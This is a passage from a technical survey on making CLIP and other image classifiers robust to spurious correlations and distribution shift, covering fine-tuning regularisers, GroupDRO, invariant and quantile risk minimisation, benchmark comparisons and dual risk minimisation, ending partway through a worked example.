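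*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that CounterAnimal divides its images according to CLIP's accuracy, so a lower score on the harder group need not come from the background. If so, the comparison with ImageNet models is also biased against CLIP. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because it was built from a ResNet-50's mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that most earlier tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models and may make CLIP look more robust than it is.

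In contrast to CounterAnimal, *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers were. It also found more than 220 failure cases by looking for internal components of CLIP that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident ImageNet predictions. Some of the failures involved spurious visual cues, while others came from ambiguous class names or writing in the image. CLIP clearly has unreliable features, but it isn't clear that it depends on them more than other models do.

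### What pre-training can and cannot fix

A model with excellent features can still learn a misleading shortcut from its fine-tuning data. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish this failure from poor extrapolation, where new images contain something the training data lacks, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs. They find that pre-training helps with extrapolation but generally not with shortcuts.

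Their theory uses logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights $w$. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$, with a suitable learning rate, then ends at

$$\hat w = w^\star_{\mathrm{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^\perp}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

As in the theory of feature distortion, training changes nothing in directions the data do not cover. Inside $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the loss has a single lowest point, $w^\star_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which training reaches from any starting point. In the ski example, the training photographs include scenes with and without snow, so the data alone determine the final weight on snow. Pre-training would matter for features the photographs lack, such as the lines of a pencil drawing.

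Experiments on altered versions of ImageNet followed this pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, and measured their effective robustness relative to the same architecture trained from scratch. Effective robustness was close to zero when a colour tint matched the label in training but not in testing, and when only the class frequencies changed. It was substantial when the test images were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training.

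Natural shifts mix the two kinds of failure, so the researchers trained a classifier to separate test images that resembled ImageNet photographs from the rest. They evaluated 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, effective robustness was much higher for the images unlike ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.8 points, even though the largest pre-training set had two billion image-text pairs.

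The theorem assumes that training reaches the minimum of a loss with no penalty term, so it does not cover L2-SP or weight averaging. Both methods can weaken a shortcut along with the useful changes.

Changing the fine-tuning data is more direct. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on the full dataset gave it very little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then took 32 portraits of women and edited a copy of each to give it the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning on these 64 images produced both high accuracy and high effective robustness, though none showed a man. Pre-training had given the model the ability to extrapolate from women to men, and the edited pairs removed the shortcut. Making the pairs required someone to decide that the label should depend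 only on hair.

### Core features that the classifier underuses

A model that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested each model on birds against ordinary backgrounds and against plain grey. The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst group. A group is a combination of bird type and background for ordinary backgrounds, and just the bird type for grey ones.

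| Training images | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The model trained only on matching backgrounds failed on most images in its worst group, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the other models did. Its core features were intact, but the background outweighed them. The last row shows that good core features are not enough. A model trained only on grey backgrounds did only slightly better on ordinary backgrounds than the model trained on 95% matching backgrounds, because its training never required it to ignore ordinary backgrounds.

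Kirichenko and colleagues correct the weighting with deep feature reweighting (DFR). They freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer on a small held-out set in which every combination of class and background is equally common. DFR matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests of spurious correlation with a fraction of the compute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined it with CLIP pre-training on FMoW, balancing the data by region. Each technique gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave more. The two techniques corrected errors on almost entirely different images, which supports the view that they address different failures.

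Retraining the last layer cannot recover what the encoder has lost. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on domino images like those of Trivedi and colleagues. When the easy digit always matched the label, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Retraining the last layer still recovered the core feature when it was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers.

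The main practical obstacle is building the balanced dataset, because someone has to know which non-core feature is misleading and label it in every image.

### Building the choice into fine-tuning

Three methods try to suppress unreliable features during fine-tuning without such labels. One uses a language model's list of distractions, another uses a dictionary of CLIP's own features, and the third uses edited images.

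StarFT (Spurious Textual Alignment Regularization) adds a penalty to FLYP's contrastive loss. A language model first lists likely distractions, such as "mountains", "beach" and "desert". During training, StarFT attaches these words to the class captions, which gives texts such as "a photo of a dog in the mountains". It then compares each image with the altered captions of the other classes in the batch. If $q_i$ holds the fine-tuned model's matching probabilities for image $i$ and $\tilde q_i$ those of the original CLIP, the penalty is

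$$R_{\text{StarFT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\left[\,\tilde q_i\ \Vert\ q_i\,\right]$$

If fine-tuning strengthens the link between a mountain background and some class, these probabilities move away from CLIP's and the penalty grows. It discourages new associations of this kind but does not remove the ones CLIP already has.

*StarFT* reports Waterbirds results for models fine-tuned only on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy fell from 25.9% for the original CLIP to 21.5% after FLYP, but rose to 40.2% after StarFT. Average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.1%. Staying close to the original CLIP cannot by itself explain a score above the original's. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, may have improved the model's recognition of birds while StarFT's penalty limited what it learned about backgrounds.

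SAE-FT uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 entries, and the code $s$ for any one image uses only 16 of them. Many entries correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder". The autoencoder learns from the original CLIP's embeddings and then stays fixed. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's embedding during fine-tuning, $\Delta s$ the change in its code, $W_d$ the dictionary and $p$ its number of entries. The penalty is

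$$R_{\text{SAE-FT}} = \lambda_1\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\ s^0_k = 0}\lvert s_k\rvert$$

The first term penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express. The second penalises any concept that is active now but was inactive for that image in the original CLIP ($s_k^0 = 0$). Strengthening or weakening a concept that was already active adds nothing to the second term. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT made the "pirate ship" entry stronger than the "schooner" entry, which corrected the prediction.

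*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* also measured how many of each image's active dictionary entries stayed active after fine-tuning. The overlap with the original CLIP was 0.19 after standard fine-tuning, 0.67 with a squared penalty on the change in the embedding and 0.78 with SAE-FT. But SAE-FT preserves concepts without selecting the core ones. If CLIP's code for a photograph of a husky includes snow, SAE-FT lets the model amplify snow as freely as it amplifies the dog's face.

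Xiao and colleagues offer a more explicit way to separate an object from its context. Their causal model resembles the one above, with an unobserved factor such as time or place linking the object to its surroundings. To break this link, they use a heat map of which patches contribute most to the label, mask those patches and fill the gaps from another image. The result might contain the flowers around a butterfly but not the butterfly. A model that has learned to infer butterflies from flowers would still produce butterfly features, whereas the original CLIP should not. Training the model to match CLIP's features on this image therefore discourages the shortcut:

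$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \beta\,\lVert f_\theta(x_{\text{cf}}) - f_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the ordinary image, and $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta_0}$ are the current and original image encoders. The altered image $x_{\text{cf}}$ is a counterfactual sample, showing what the scene might have looked like with a different object.

The argument assumes that the original CLIP does not itself use context to identify the object. The Hard ImageNet results cast doubt on this, since removing the object hardly changed the image's similarity to the default prompt. The masks are also imprecise. At one setting, they covered 65% of the object's area but 39% of the whole image.

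### Does selection beat keeping everything?

The fairest test changes only how a method selects features. The three methods above each have a comparison close to this, and so does *Dual Risk Minimization*, which trains the model partly on soft labels (class probabilities derived from the original CLIP). Its comparison computes these labels from default prompts instead of concept descriptions. The table gives OOD scores in the usual metric for each dataset, and the four-variant averages leave out ObjectNet.

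| Test data | CLIP model | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ImageNet variants | ViT-B/16 | StarFT with random words: 63.8 | StarFT with distracting words: 64.2 | +0.4 |
| Four ImageNet variants | ViT-B/16 | Squared penalty on embeddings: 64.5 | SAE-FT: 64.6 | +0.1 |
| Five ImageNet variants | ViT-B/32 | Random patches masked: 52.7 | Object masked: 53.1 | +0.4 |
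| FMoW | ViT-B/16 | Squared penalty on embeddings: 42.8 | SAE-FT: 42.8 | 0.0 |
| iWildCam | ViT-B/16 | Squared penalty on embeddings: 34.7 | SAE-FT: 38.1 | +3.4 |
| iWildCam | ViT-L/14 | Soft labels from default prompts: 45.1 | Soft labels from concept descriptions: 49.2 | +4.1 |

On the ImageNet variants, nearly all of the improvement comes from staying close to the original CLIP. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, standard fine-tuning scored 44.2%, and matching CLIP's features on unaltered images raised this to 51.3%. Masking and refilling random patches added 1.4 points, and targeting the object added another 0.4. In StarFT, applying the penalty to plain class captions raised the average from 60.6% to 63.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points. Adding random words recovered most of that loss. The type of distraction mattered little. Words about texture or image resolution did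 slightly better under shift than words about backgrounds (64.7% against 64.4% for the full method).

The SAE-FT paper describes the method's gains over direct penalties as marginal. The method's performance also depends on the design of the autoencoder. Doubling the number of active entries from 16 to 32 lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 78.5% to 72.0%, although the penalty was not retuned for the new setting.

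The two iWildCam results are more encouraging but less certain. SAE-FT's lead of 3.4 points is only about twice the standard deviation of its score between runs (1.6 points). The squared penalty also scored lower than standard fine-tuning (34.7 against 35.6), which makes it a weak baseline on this dataset.

Concept descriptions give the largest gain in the table, but the gain isn't purely in robustness, since the ID score rose even more, from 54.4 to 61.8. Three other variants in the same ablation also have an OOD score of exactly 45.1, and one of them also has an ID score of 54.4. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so an independent rerun would be worthwhile.

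Comparisons between complete methods show larger differences. With ViT-B/16, *Dual Risk Minimization* reports OOD scores of 40.0 on iWildCam and 45.9 on FMoW for its method, compared with 36.6 and 41.3 for Lipsum-FT. However, the two methods also differ in their training losses and how they make predictions, so these results cannot isolate the effect of selection.

The ImageNet variants may be poor tests of selection. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch mainly change how an image depicts an object, whereas selection should help most when a familiar background appears with the wrong class. Waterbirds creates that conflict, and StarFT's worst-group accuracy there was 40.2%, compared with 27.1% for CaRot and 24.8% for CAR-FT, which deliberately preserves context information. The comparison between random and distracting words used only ImageNet and its variants, so it doesn't show how much of StarFT's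 13-point lead over CaRot comes from the choice of words. Running the random-word version of StarFT on Waterbirds would show this.

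## What is worst-case risk minimisation, and why has it been hard to use?

Most of the methods described so far minimise an average loss during fine-tuning, but a model with a low average loss can still fail badly in some domains. Worst-case risk minimisation (WRM) instead chooses the model whose highest loss in any domain is as low as possible. It works well when the training data contain every group that matters and each example has a group label. In fair tests on unfamiliar domains, it has usually done no better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and sometimes much worse.

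### Average loss and worst-case loss

The risk of a model in a domain $d$ is its expected loss there. For a classifier with parameters $\theta$ and the cross-entropy loss, the risk and the WRM objective are

$$R_d(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_d}\big[-\log \hat p_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \min_{\theta}\ \max_{d\in\mathcal D}\ R_d(\theta)$$

Here $p_d$ is the distribution of images and labels in domain $d$, and $\mathcal D$ is the set of all domains the model might face.

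*Dual Risk Minimization* traces this principle to a 1945 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Wald had already defined such rules in 1939, according to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) covers them alongside rules that minimise an average risk. Machine learning researchers often call the approach distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

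Suppose 90% of the training photographs come from camera A and 10% from camera B. One model relies on the background and another on the animal's markings.

| Model | Loss at camera A | Loss at camera B | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| Markings | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

ERM selects the background model and WRM selects the markings model. ERM's choice depends on the mix of photographs and would switch if camera B supplied more than about 15% of them, while WRM's choice would stay the same.

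WRM's choice depends instead on which domains are included. Suppose the model will also face camera C, which works at night and barely shows the animals, and that the losses there are 0.60 for the background model and 1.80 for the markings model. The background model now has the lower worst-case loss. Nobody can calculate these losses without data from camera C, and Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that the general problem cannot be solved without assumptions about how domains can differ. Practical methods therefore replace the maximum over all domains with a quantity that can be computed from the training data.

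### GroupDRO

The most direct replacement is the maximum over groups in the training data. GroupDRO, developed by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, needs a group label for every training example. A group can be a domain or a combination of a class and a misleading cue, such as waterbirds on land. The method keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and repeats three steps:

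1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta_q$ is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the model by gradient descent on the example's loss, multiplied by the new $q_g$.

With two groups at weight 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, an example with loss 1.5 raises its group's weight to 0.537, while one with loss 0.1 raises it only to 0.502. Groups with high losses therefore count for more in training until the model improves on them. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

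This procedure can fail with a large network that fits every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the average and worst-case losses are both near their minimum and the weights have almost nothing to correct. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, ERM and GroupDRO both classified essentially all the training images correctly, and both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group.

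Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by ending training early or by penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%. ERM's fell to 37.8%, because a network that cannot fit all the data lowers its average loss by fitting common groups at the expense of rare ones.

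In their fairest comparison, they tune the regularisation separately for each method. They also include upweighting, a simpler method that samples every group equally often. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the misleading cue. The table gives average / worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
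|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, upweighting achieved more than 85% of the worst-group gain, so most of the benefit came from balancing the groups. Adjusting the weights during training was essential only on MultiNLI.

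Small groups are also easier to memorise. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, and its accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant to tune, gives small groups more weight in training. With the strong weight penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

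### Invariant risk minimisation

A misleading cue can work in every training domain and fail later. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that minimising the worst training risk doesn't remove such a cue. In their example, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

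The variance $\sigma^2$, which is also the variance of $X_1$, is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor of $Y$ from both inputs weights $X_1$ by $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$.

| | Domain with σ² = 10 | Domain with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights on X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Squared error using both | 0.91 | 0.95 |
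| Best weight on X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error using X₁ alone | 10 | 20 |

ERM and WRM over the training domains both rely on $X_2$, because doing so greatly reduces the error in each one. If a new domain breaks the link between $X_2$ and the target and sets $X_2$ to a million, both will predict more than 900,000. The rule that uses only $X_1$ is unaffected, and its best weight is the same in both training domains.

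Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for this kind of agreement. It seeks a feature encoder $\Phi$ for which a single head $w$ is optimal in every training domain at once. In the example, $X_1$ alone qualifies, while the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ does not because the two domains call for different heads. Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best head in every domain for every candidate encoder, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

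$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{d}\left[R_d(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big\lVert \nabla_{w}\,R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\rVert^2\right]$$

In this version, $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. If changing $w$ from 1 would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero, and the penalty pushes the model to change. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement between domains and less to accuracy.

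*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the main guarantee that the result stays invariant in new domains covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training domains. The evidence that distinguishes a stable cue from an unstable one can also be weak. In the example, the best weight on $X_2$ differs by only 0.04 between the two domains.

IRM can beat GroupDRO at classifying coloured digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The shape gives the right answer 75% of the time, and the colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. Colour is the better cue even in the worse training domain, so minimising the worst-domain risk, as GroupDRO does, still favours using it. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments, which began training with a period of ERM, GroupDRO scored 29.0%, ERM 27.9% and IRM 69.7%. A model trained on grey digits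 scored 72.1%. Without the initial ERM period, IRM reached only 52.5%.

### Quantile risk minimisation

The worst case can also be so unlikely that preparing for it costs too much. Eastwood and colleagues propose a compromise, quantile risk minimisation (QRM), which treats domains as random draws and minimises the risk that the model stays below with probability $\alpha$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \inf\big\{\,t : \Pr_{d}\big(R_d(\theta)\le t\big)\ge \alpha\,\big\}$$

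At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the median risk, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the worst case. Consider three models and ten equally likely cameras:

| Losses over the ten cameras | Average | 0.9 quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at seven, 1.5 at three | **0.52** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 at nine, 3.0 at one | 0.66 | **0.4** | 3.0 |
| 0.9 at all ten | 0.90 | 0.9 | **0.9** |

Each criterion selects a different model. QRM at $\alpha = 0.9$ selects the one with a very high loss at one camera and low losses at the other nine.

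The practical algorithm, EQRM, measures the risk in each training domain, fits a smooth distribution to these values and minimises its $\alpha$-quantile. Smoothing extends the distribution beyond the largest risk seen in training. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the quantile depends more on the spread of the risks, which pushes the model towards equal risk in every domain. On the coloured digits, EQRM reached 71.4%.

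On iWildCam, Eastwood and colleagues measured the loss at each of the 48 unfamiliar cameras:

| Method | Mean loss | 0.9 quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

GroupDRO had a higher loss than ERM even at the worst new camera, so minimising the maximum loss over training cameras did not minimise it over new ones. EQRM did better in every column, although the last column depends on a single camera per method. With $\alpha = 0.25$, however, its mean loss was 2.03, the highest of any method.

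On a second dataset, of molecules, EQRM at $\alpha = 0.99$ reduced the worst loss from ERM's 16.04 to 7.16 and raised the mean loss only from 0.051 to 0.053. The IRM and GroupDRO results on this dataset can't be used for comparison, because their quantiles are identical to those for iWildCam and incompatible with their reported means, which suggests a copying error.

### The WILDS baselines and DomainBed

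When Koh and colleagues introduced WILDS, they tested GroupDRO and IRM against ERM on its datasets. They used a separate OOD validation set to tune IRM's penalty and choose when to stop training. The table gives OOD test scores in each dataset's own metric, where higher is better.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals) | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
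| RxRx1 (cell images) | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | 51.2 | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellite images) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (code completion) | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

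Both methods beat ERM only on CivilComments. Some of their shortfalls on other datasets, such as GroupDRO's on Camelyon17, are small compared with the variation between runs, but those on iWildCam, RxRx1 and the molecule dataset are clear.

CivilComments is also the only dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. Its worst-performing group is a minority, and GroupDRO helped by giving that group more weight. IRM improved results there because its implementation sampled the minority more often, not because of its penalty. The other nine datasets involve new domains, which GroupDRO was not originally designed to handle. For example, the training camera with the highest loss may take blurry pictures, and concentrating on it need not help with a different camera. As a partial remedy, Arjovsky and colleagues mention subtracting a baseline from each domain's risk so that noisy domains don't dominate.

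Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached a similar conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. They compared nine algorithms under identical conditions, with 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy in percent on unseen domains, for three ways of choosing the settings.

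| Validation data | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM baseline also outperformed earlier published results, probably because they combined a larger network with strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They note that other methods might also improve from the same changes.

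IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from the coloured digits, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM trailed ERM by an average of 1.8 points. When the methods were tuned on held-out images from the training domains, IRM's advantage on the digits vanished too (51.8% against 52.0%). Colour also predicts the label in those images, which makes it hard to use them to tune a method designed to ignore colour.

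Eastwood and colleagues object that average accuracy can hide improvements in the worst domains. This is a fair criticism of DomainBed as a test of worst-case methods, and most of its datasets have only a few domains. But it doesn't help the case for GroupDRO, which was also worse than ERM at the upper quantiles on iWildCam. On five of the DomainBed datasets, EQRM averaged 64.1% and ERM 63.3%.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

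These early results still influence how the methods are compared. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that conventional domain generalisation methods have not consistently beaten ERM under fair model selection, while ensembles have done so by a large margin. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints older scores of 85.5% for ERM, 84.4% for GroupDRO and 83.5% for IRM on PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches. When papers reuse the same runs, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

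In a newer study, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested methods on known misleading cues instead of unseen domains. They compared GroupDRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a model's predictions, deliberately using little data and very strong spurious correlations. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds minimally edited images to the training data to break the misleading correlation. However, the study applied GroupDRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, which may have put GroupDRO at a disadvantage.

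For CLIP, the evidence is more indirect. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that domain-adversarial training, which makes features from different domains hard to tell apart, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Like IRM, this method is meant to make the model ignore differences between domains, but it uses a different criterion, so the result only suggests that IRM might also do worse.

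Recent methods for CLIP mostly rely on preserving pre-trained features. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well each test image's embedding matched the text for its correct class before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect for images with a good initial match and could be almost zero for those with a poor one. Every method they evaluated performed badly on these poorly matched images. Better pre-training has therefore raised benchmark scores without solving the problem that WRM addresses, which is failure in the domains where the model is weakest.

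### Missing groups and missing labels

GroupDRO depends heavily on having at least a few training examples of the groups that matter. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested it on two versions of Waterbirds. When the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 87.2%. When the background matched in every image, GroupDRO had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water to give more weight to, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 56.5%.

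The makeup of a group can also change between training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost considerable worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, which was designed for such changes, remained robust.

Group labels are often the larger practical problem. Of the methods compared in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), only GroupDRO needs them for the training data. Several others need them only for validation, and a few need none. Delzer and Bender tried to produce the labels automatically by clustering heat maps of what the model responded to, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority group was very small. They also found that having few minority examples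 in the validation set made the choice of settings unreliable, which is a serious problem for GroupDRO because it is so sensitive to regularisation.

ImageNet has no domain labels. If all its images count as a single domain, the maximum loss over training domains equals the average loss, so GroupDRO reduces to ERM. *Dual Risk Minimization* therefore replaces the worst-case risk with a stand-in based on class descriptions, which needs only one training domain.

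### Where the groups are known

GroupDRO is best justified when a deployed model will face the same groups as in training but in unknown proportions. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In the two-camera example, the markings model's loss stays at or below 0.40 for every mix of photographs from A and B, while the background model's can reach 1.50.

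Many applications have this structure. Sagawa and colleagues cite batch effects in biology, and image artefacts and patient demographics in medicine. Their supplementary experiments suggest that GroupDRO can still work when the groups are imperfectly specified. On CivilComments, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Upweighting and last-layer retraining are simpler to try first, and both need some of the same labels.

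## How does dual risk minimisation combine average and worst-case risk?

Dual risk minimisation (DRM) adds a second term to the ordinary training loss to stand in for the worst-case risk. This term compares the model's predictions with those of a classifier that uses only each image's core features, which DRM estimates from CLIP and written class descriptions. Li, Xie and colleagues presented DRM in *Dual Risk Minimization* (NeurIPS 2024). Their derivation explains the form of the loss but does not prove that minimising it lowers the worst-case risk.

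### From a limit on the worst case to a weighted sum

The derivation starts from the view that a robust model should do well on average while keeping its worst-case performance acceptable. As a constrained problem, this is

$$\text{minimise}\ \ R_s(\theta)\ \ \text{over}\ \theta, \quad \text{with}\quad R_d(\theta)\le\alpha\ \ \text{for every}\ d\in\mathcal D$$

Here $R_s$ is the risk in the training domain, $\mathcal D$ is the set of all possible domains, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable risk. If $\alpha$ is large, the limit has no effect and the problem reduces to ERM. As $\alpha$ falls towards the lowest worst-case risk that any model can achieve, the problem becomes WRM. If $\alpha$ is below that risk, the problem has no solution.

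In the earlier example with two cameras, the background model had an average loss of 0.24 and a worst loss of 1.50, and the markings model had 0.31 and 0.40. With $\alpha = 2$, both models are acceptable, and the background model is chosen for its lower average loss. With $\alpha = 1$, only the markings model is acceptable, and its average loss is 0.07 higher.

The next step replaces the fixed limit with a price $\lambda'$ on worst-case risk. This gives the Lagrangian dual problem:

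$$\max_{\lambda' \ge 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[R_s(\theta) + \lambda' \max_{d\in\mathcal D} R_d(\theta)\Big] - \lambda'\alpha$$

According to Theorem 1 of *Dual Risk Minimization*, the two problems have the same optimal value, a property called strong duality. Once the multiplier is fixed at its optimal value $\lambda^*$, $\lambda^*\alpha$ is a constant, so the task is to minimise $R_s(\theta) + \lambda^* \max_d R_d(\theta)$. In the camera example, this weighted sum is lower for the markings model at any multiplier above about 0.064.

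In the experiments, the researchers try weights from 1 to 5 and keep the one that does best on in-distribution validation data, rather than setting $\alpha$. Since those data come from familiar domains, this choice does not enforce any particular limit on the worst-case risk.

### A core-feature classifier as the stand-in

Worst-case risk is a maximum over all possible domains, which can't be computed, so DRM uses a substitute. The argument is that if the domains are varied enough, relying on a non-core feature will almost always hurt performance in some of them, so a model that minimises the worst-case risk should use only core features.

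Suppose an ideal extractor could report the core features of any image, with some uncertainty when they are hard to make out. Let $p_c(y\mid x)$ be the best classifier that anyone could build on its output. The stand-in is the model's risk on training images when this classifier supplies the labels:

$$R_s^c(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_s}\Big[\sum_{y} p_c(y\mid x)\,\log \hat p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

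It is lowest when the model's predictions match those of $p_c$. The DRM objective is then

$$\min_\theta\ R_s(\theta) + \lambda R_s^c(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a single classifier free to make any prediction, this objective has a simple solution. Let $p_s(y\mid x)$ be the probability of each label in the training domain given everything in the image. The best prediction is a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities:

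$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_s(y\mid x) + \lambda\, p_c(y\mid x)}{1+\lambda}$$

The earlier ski example shows why the combination can work better than either part alone. The table gives the probability of skis in the two cases where snow and shape lead to different answers.

| Photograph | Snow and shape | Shape only | Weighted average, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of skis, no snow | 29% | 91% | 76% |
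| Obstructed view, snow | 96% | 50% | 62% |

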